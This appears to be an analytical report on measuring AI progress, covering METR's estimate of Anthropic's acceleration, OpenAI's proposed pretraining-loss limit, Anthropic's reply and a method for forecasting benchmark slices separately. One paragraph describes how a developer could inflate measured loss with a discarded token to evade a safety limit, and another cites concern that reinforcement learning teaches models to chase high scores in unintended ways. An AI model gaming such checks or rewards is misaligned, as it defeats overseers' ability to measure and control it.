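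The figures in Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) rest largely on AECI, Anthropic's version of the ECI. Since October 2025, AECI has risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR suggests that either Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models.

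These numbers make some acceleration likely, but the index alone cannot explain it. METR tentatively attributes about 80 percent of the current speed-up to AI helping with the research. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute is not the cause. METR also thinks that factors other than AI probably contributed to the acceleration in late 2025.

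Separating the trend by company suggests another explanation. The blogger nostalgebraist (2024) observes in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread still active after METR's report, that the leading ECI score began to rise about twice as fast in 2024. The speedup came from OpenAI, which had introduced reasoning models trained by reinforcement learning, a method that rewards a model for successful outputs. Anthropic's trend sped up by a similar factor, but not until late 2025.

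Anthropic may therefore have had a later version of OpenAI's speed-up. The timing fits, but METR had access to internal evidence that the blogger did not, and similar changes in slope can have different causes at two companies. In either case, the combined trend hides that each company sped up once, at different times. A forecaster who treats the two changes as successive doublings of the industry's pace will overestimate future progress.

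### Perplexity as a speed limit

In November 2026, OpenAI proposed a different summary metric, perplexity, as a basis for limits on AI development. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), argues that most AI methods draw on intelligence that comes from one simple process, training a model to predict a very large body of data. Perplexity measures how well that process has worked, so Pachocki wants developers to compare it and use it in shared safety standards.

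OpenAI measures a model's loss, the logarithm of perplexity, on code from internal projects that it keeps out of training. It takes this measurement after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) reports a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5. OpenAI's models began to solve open problems in mathematics at a loss of about 0.76. Under the chief scientist's proposal, companies would agree not to go below a certain loss until their methods for monitoring AI behaviour reached a specific milestone. On 30 November, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman published an essay supporting agreed limits.

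Loss can be measured before a model has learned to act as an assistant or agent, and it has no ceiling that current models are about to reach. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes that it has remained a useful measure of progress while many benchmarks have become obsolete. It also reflects gains from more efficient training methods, which a limit on computing power would miss. For that reason, a METR employee quoted in Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), speaking personally, preferred it to limits on compute alone.

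Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan replied for the company in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's own loss curve and agreed that loss can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. However, he objected that reinforcement learning comes later and adds abilities that pretraining loss cannot measure. The figures below are from his post, as reported by the Chinese technology blog 极客慢生活 in *预训练损失为啥防不住强化学习带来的AI失对齐风险呢？* (2026).

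| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.902–0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.902–0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902–0.904 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

From GPT-4o to o3, the index rose by 22 points with almost no change in loss. A loss limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher. *Don't Worry About the Vase* points out that OpenAI's loss changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. Anyone who forecast capabilities from loss would have missed most of the progress in those years.

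The loss then began to fall much faster. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's data and found a decline of about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and 0.156 a year afterwards. A further drop of 0.1 would take four and a half years at the first rate and less than eight months at the second. The timing of fast progress therefore looks very different when measured by loss than by AECI, whatever a given loss means in practice.

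A company could also manipulate the measurement. Suppose a model gave 4 percent of its probability to a meaningless token at every step, and the developer removed that token before anyone used the model. Its measured loss would rise by −ln 0.96, or 0.041 nats, but its answers would be unchanged. That is more than the difference in loss between GPT-4o and GPT-4.5, assuming OpenAI uses natural logarithms. An outside evaluator with access to the model could detect this trick, but subtler ones might be harder to find.

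Comparing companies is difficult even when everyone is honest, because each tests on its own code and models may divide text into tokens differently. The Rupture Brief notes that neither OpenAI essay names an outside verifier, while Kaplan's post raises the possibility of placing evaluators inside the companies. Kaplan also worries that a limit on pretraining would lead developers to rely more on reinforcement learning, which "may be a more dangerous path" because it can teach models to pursue high scores in unintended ways.

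Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimated how much progress such a limit would leave untouched. The data cover 19 reasoning models with downloadable weights, released between January 2025 and July 2026. Ivanov predicted each model's ECI from two things, its loss before reasoning training and its release date. At a fixed loss, the index still rose by 6.9 points a year. The best open models as a group improved by 13.3 points a year, so the part that a limit on loss would not directly affect is

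6.9 / 13.3 ≈ 52 percent

with a 95 percent interval from 35 to 75 percent. The result hardly changed when Ivanov measured loss on web text instead of code. On this estimate, even a perfectly enforced limit would reduce the pace by only about half. The reduction could be smaller if companies moved more money and staff into the later stages of training, and the estimate may not apply to the leading closed models.

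The evidence favours Kaplan's view that loss is inadequate as the only limit, but it does not justify discarding loss, since pretraining seems to supply a substantial part of recent gains. The two sides are closer than they may appear, because Pachocki's proposal, as Kaplan describes it, bases the limits on loss "and other measurements". The remaining questions are which measurements to use and who checks them. Average loss gives little weight to rare but important abilities such as recalling distant information, so at least some of the other measurements should test specific capabilities.

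### Forecasting the parts separately

Ivanov's calculation separates two sources of progress that the ECI combines. A forecaster can do the same with the parts of a benchmark or index:

1. Divide the items into slices that are likely to improve for different reasons, using rules chosen before looking at the trends.
2. Fit each slice on a scale where its trend is roughly straight. For success rates, a common choice is the logarithm of the odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), which prevents a forecast from passing 100 percent.
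3. Forecast each slice, with its uncertainty.
4. Combine the forecasts only at the end. A weighted sum gives the future index, but if a harmful task requires every ability at once, the forecaster should estimate the chance of completing all the steps instead.
5. Repeat the exercise using only older models, and compare the forecasts with the results of later ones.

The last step should split the data by release date. A forecaster who holds out models at random fits the curve partly to newer models and then uses it to predict older ones, which is much easier than predicting future ones.

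Applied to the invented index, this method predicts the following values for the next two years.

| Year | Easy slice | Target slice | Index from both slices | Index from a single S-shaped curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.99 | 0.15 | 0.82 | 0.88 |
| 6 | 1.00 | 0.27 | 0.85 | 0.93 |

By year 6 the index passes 0.84, where it had seemed likely to stop. A single curve fitted to the total avoids this false plateau, but it overestimates the index and does not forecast the target capability.

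When fitted to only the first three years, the separate forecasts also predict year 4 better than the single curve does. They give an index of 0.79 and the single curve gives 0.85, while the true value is 0.78. This is expected because the example was built from two steady trends. With real data, the forecaster has to find out whether the slices are more regular than the total.

#### The price in noise

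Separate trends are harder to estimate because each depends on fewer items. Suppose the invented index has 1,000 items, 200 of them in the target slice. In the first year, a model would be expected to solve only two of those 200, with a 13 percent chance of solving none. Given sampling error alone, the odds of solving an item in the slice could be growing by a factor of anywhere from about 1.4 to 3 each year. The forecast of 15 percent for year 5 has a 95 percent interval from 8 to 28 percent.

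The single curve gives a much narrower interval, from 0.86 to 0.90 for the index, but that interval accounts only for sampling error and assumes that one curve describes the total. If the two slices continue on their separate trends, the true value will be 0.82, below this range. The wide interval is more useful for decisions about the target capability because it shows how little the data can rule out.

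Tests of finer models have had mixed results. In METR's analysis of time horizons, a version with one shared slope for all models predicted unseen groups of tasks better than a version with a separate slope for each model. The extra flexibility mostly added noise. But finer models did better than the alternatives in work by Kearns and in work by Wu and Lo, although Wu and Lo already knew the results they were trying to predict.

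None of these tests compares how well separate forecasts and a single index predict the results of later models. Epoch AI has some of the data needed for that comparison, since it checks for acceleration on four measures, including the ECI, METR's time horizon and a mathematics index built from individual questions. A fair comparison would fix the slices, curves and weights in advance, then score both methods on the next generation of models.

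Until someone runs that test, partial pooling is a reasonable compromise. The forecaster estimates a trend for each slice but pulls it towards the average trend, more strongly when the slice has fewer items. This limits how much a lucky result in a small slice can distort the forecast. It can also hide a real departure from the average when there is still little evidence for it, so anyone forecasting a dangerous capability should publish the unpooled estimate as well.
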